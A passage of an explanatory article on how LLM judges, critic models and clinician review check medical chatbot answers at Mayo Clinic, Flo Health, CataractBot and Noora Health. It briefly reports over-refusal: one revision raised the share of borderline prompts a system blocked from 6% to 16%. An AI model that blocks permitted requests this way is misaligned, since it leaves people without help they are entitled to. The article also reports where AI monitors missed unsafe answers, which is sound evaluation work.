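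The partners have since started a small pilot on WhatsApp. Xu, Jha and Gottron write in *Building a Maternal Health Chatbot* that the next phase will randomly assign users to the old or the new service and compare their usage and self-reported health behaviour. The team does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. Neither usage nor self-reported behaviour would show how often the chatbot gives unsafe advice, so clinicians will still need to read a sample of its answers.

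The wider programme had enrolled 201,813 women by August 2025, according to Munjral, Rawat and colleagues in *Chat-Based Decision Support System for the Maternal Health Journey in Assam, India*. They expect the final analysis in 2027 and will compare the quality of care before and after the service began, without a randomised control group.

### Why did the Mayo Clinic's judge do better?

Collaco and colleagues tested the Mayo Clinic's judge on 1,285 interactions. It agreed with physicians much more closely (kappa 0.85) than the Indian judge's correctness scores agreed with those of its experts (kappa 0.31).

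The Mayo judge's narrower task probably helped, since it chose one of four labels while the Indian judge gave 14 scores. The Mayo judge could also use a separate library of approved material in addition to the guidance in its prompt. It had information about which operation the patient was having, whereas the Indian judge often had only a brief question from a woman whose stage of pregnancy was unknown.

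The Mayo team also prepared its judge more carefully. Two physicians put 132 invented questions to the assistant, including borderline cases, and the team revised the judge's prompt based on the mistakes the judge made. It then froze the prompt and tested it on questions from 112 real patients. Two physicians separately graded each interaction using the same labels as the judge, then settled their disagreements.

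Part of the difference in kappa is statistical, because kappa tends to be lower when one verdict is rare. Physicians found 28% of the Mayo answers incorrect, whereas experts found serious errors of correctness in only 3% of the Indian ones. The Indian judge would therefore probably have had a lower kappa even if it had been as good as the Mayo judge.

The Mayo results suggest how a judge could save clinicians time. The judge there flagged 372 of the 1,285 answers (29%). If physicians had read only those, they would have seen 90% of the incorrect answers. The judges that DeLucia and colleagues tested on omissions would have saved clinicians almost no reading.

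This arrangement would have let 35 incorrect answers through, and we don't know whether any of them were dangerous. Collaco and colleagues examined the judge's reasons only in the 50 cases where it marked down an in-scope answer that physicians had accepted.

| Judge's main objection | Cases |
|---|---|
| Answer incomplete or not specific enough | 25 |
| Generic or overly cautious emergency referral | 10 |
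| Evidence didn't fit the patient or procedure | 7 |
| Unclear or conflicting timing | 5 |
| Missing warning or referral advice | 3 |

In the second row, the assistant told patients to call emergency services without addressing their particular concern or explaining when to contact the surgical team. The physicians accepted these cautious answers, but the judge rejected them. Rejecting them may still have been reasonable, because a patient worried about a surgical drain may need the surgical team rather than an ambulance.

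The study was also retrospective, so the judge never affected anyone's care. Collaco and colleagues propose that a future service use the judge to screen low-risk answers when its confidence is high and send the rest to physicians, but they have not tested how much time this would save or what it would miss.

### The same model on a narrower question

The Mayo and Indian projects differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of a narrower task. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) comes closer because it gave the same model two tasks on the same replies from mental health chatbots. As a judge, Llama 3.3 70B marked 55 of 65 replies as needing a crisis resource, such as a helpline number, although all 65 already contained one. When the researchers asked the model only to report which facts a reply contained, it found the resource in 54 of those 55.

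The model could therefore detect the helpline number, but its verdict did not take the number into account. A health service could use a model to extract the facts and a simple program to apply the clinicians' rules to them.

This arrangement also has drawbacks. On the one check with reference answers, the rule-based system raised false crisis alarms in 48.1% of cases, compared with 28.4% for the judge. In a test for excessive refusals, a revision raised the share of borderline prompts the system blocked from 6% to 16%. The clinicians' new rules accounted for only 6 of the 50 extra blocks. The rest came from the team's rewording of the prompt that extracts the facts, so clinicians need to check the extraction as well as the rules.

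### When a second model chooses what clinicians read

Flo Health, which makes a women's health app, tried using an LLM judge as a filter. *Safety-focused development and evaluation of an LLM sexual well-being chatbot for women* (McGee, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes the result. Most of the researchers work for Flo, and one is at the Oxford Internet Institute. The chatbot, called Expert, gives educational advice and is not meant to diagnose or handle emergencies. Flo chose sexual well-being partly because mistakes would be less dangerous than in pregnancy care.

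A second model, called the Critic, checks Expert's answers against the same rules. Flo built it on a different underlying model from Expert's so that the two would be less likely to miss the same problems. For each rule, staff wrote pairs of good and bad answers and explained the difference. On these invented cases, 84% of the Critic's flags were correct and it caught 96% of the bad answers, which met Flo's targets.

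Flo then released the chatbot to about 3% of eligible users. Clinicians were to read all the early answers and later focus on those the Critic flagged, along with complaints and rules the chatbot often broke. But when the researchers compared the Critic's flags with the clinicians' verdicts, the Critic had missed some inaccurate and potentially unsafe answers. They concluded that clinicians could not rely on it to choose which answers to read.

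The paper doesn't report how many problems the Critic missed. The Critic's 84% precision would also have been lower in real use, where bad answers were much rarer. If half the invented answers were bad, the published figures imply that the Critic wrongly flagged about 18% of the good ones. In the release, clinicians found 47 inaccurate dialogues among 5,195. At the same rates, the Critic would have caught 45 of them and raised about 930 false alarms, so about one flag in 22 would have been correct.

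The clinicians judged 11 of the 5,195 dialogues capable of minor harm, two of significant harm, and none of anything worse. But Flo had required that fewer than 0.02% of answers risk major harm, and this sample is too small to show that. By the rule of three, finding no such case in 5,195 dialogues leaves a rate of up to 0.06% plausible. Flo would have needed about 15,000 dialogues without a case to show that it met its requirement.

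Flo's plan for routine use had a similar gap. Besides the flagged conversations, clinicians would have read a random 5% each week, up to 50. At the rate seen in the release, a weekly sample of 50 would contain a potentially harmful dialogue only about once every eight weeks, so clinicians would need a long time to notice that the Critic was missing such dialogues.

Li, Li and colleagues also see the filter as a sensible early use for a judge, but suggest starting with lower-risk work such as screening documents. They recommend that services log the judge's verdicts, record which model version produced them and retest the judge regularly.

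### When clinicians check every answer

A service can also run without an LLM judge, as CataractBot does. It answers questions from cataract patients and their families at an eye hospital in Bangalore. In *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) followed it for 24 weeks, during which 318 people sent 1,992 messages.

The chatbot answers the patient within seconds and marks the answer as unverified. The patient's surgeon then checks whether the answer is accurate and complete. If the surgeon objects, the chatbot tells the patient to expect a correction and combines the surgeon's comments with its first answer. If the surgeon doesn't respond within three hours, a second doctor receives the question too. Hospital coordinators check answers to practical questions, such as those about appointments or insurance, in the same way.

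Doctors accepted 84.5% of the medical answers. When the experts corrected an answer, they added new information in 76% of cases. Missing information is the fault LLM judges have been worst at finding, so a judge might have passed many of the answers these experts improved.

The corrections also improved later answers. A senior surgeon chose which ones to add to the chatbot's library, and the share of answers that experts called accurate and complete rose from 65.6% in the first four weeks to 84.6% in the last four. In an earlier, smaller study, *CataractBot* (2024), the doctors' checks were central to patients' trust in the service.

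The checks had gaps, though. Experts often ignored questions specific to one patient, because correcting those answers would not improve the library or save them work later. As the library grew, it also accumulated conflicting advice from different doctors. And a patient could act on a wrong answer before an expert had read it. A three-hour delay may be acceptable for a question about washing after surgery but not for one about sudden loss of vision.

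The main obstacle is volume. Seven experts handled about 12 messages a day between them. The helpline run by the non-profit Noora Health, also in India, receives more than 50,000 medical questions a month, about 140 times as many.

### Clinicians write the rules and nurses override the flags

At Noora Health, nurses answer patients' questions, most of which are about pregnancy and newborn babies. A model's only role is to flag messages that may be emergencies so that nurses can deal with them first. It grades patients' messages rather than a chatbot's answers, but the service faces the same problem of dividing work between a model and clinicians.

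*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first gives the model a list of danger signs and lets it decide. The second gives it detailed rules written by clinicians. In the third, which Noora adopted, the model extracts the symptoms and an ordinary program applies the rules. One rule treats reduced fetal movement as an emergency in the second and third trimesters but not in the first. The table gives counts for 427 test messages, calculated from the published rates.

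| Design | Emergencies caught, of 147 | False alarms, of 280 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of danger signs | 83 | 44 |
| Model with clinicians' rules | 123 | 87 |
| Model extracts symptoms, program applies the rules | 119 | 73 |

Writing down the clinicians' rules made the largest difference, although some of the gain came from the system flagging more messages of every kind. Moving the decision out of the model didn't clearly change accuracy, but it made mistakes easier to trace. In one case, the system missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 because the rule applied only to women enrolled as high-risk. Clinicians could correct that by widening the rule. When the model misreads a message, engineers and clinicians review the error together.

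The clinicians' labels were also imperfect. Two clinicians labelled every message and agreed on 83% of them (kappa 0.626). When they disagreed, the senior clinician's label was final.

The system went live in June 2026 and has since sorted 152,421 messages, flagging 18.7% as emergencies. Clinicians have added 48 rules without needing engineers to test the whole system again. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms and did not report more missed emergencies than before.

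The 17.8% probably understates the share of flags that are false alarms. In the test, 38% of flags were false alarms, and emergencies made up a third of the messages. Emergencies must be rarer on the live service, which should make false alarms a larger share of the flags. Live messages may be easier to classify, but busy nurses may also leave wrong flags uncorrected. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses make mistakes under time pressure and plan to have the overrides checked.

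Noora's arrangement has an advantage over Flo's planned filter because nurses handle both flagged and unflagged messages, so they have a chance to catch an emergency that the model missed. They may still read unflagged messages less carefully because they trust the model. Noora could measure this by having clinicians label a random sample of unflagged messages without seeing the model's verdict or the nurse's reply.
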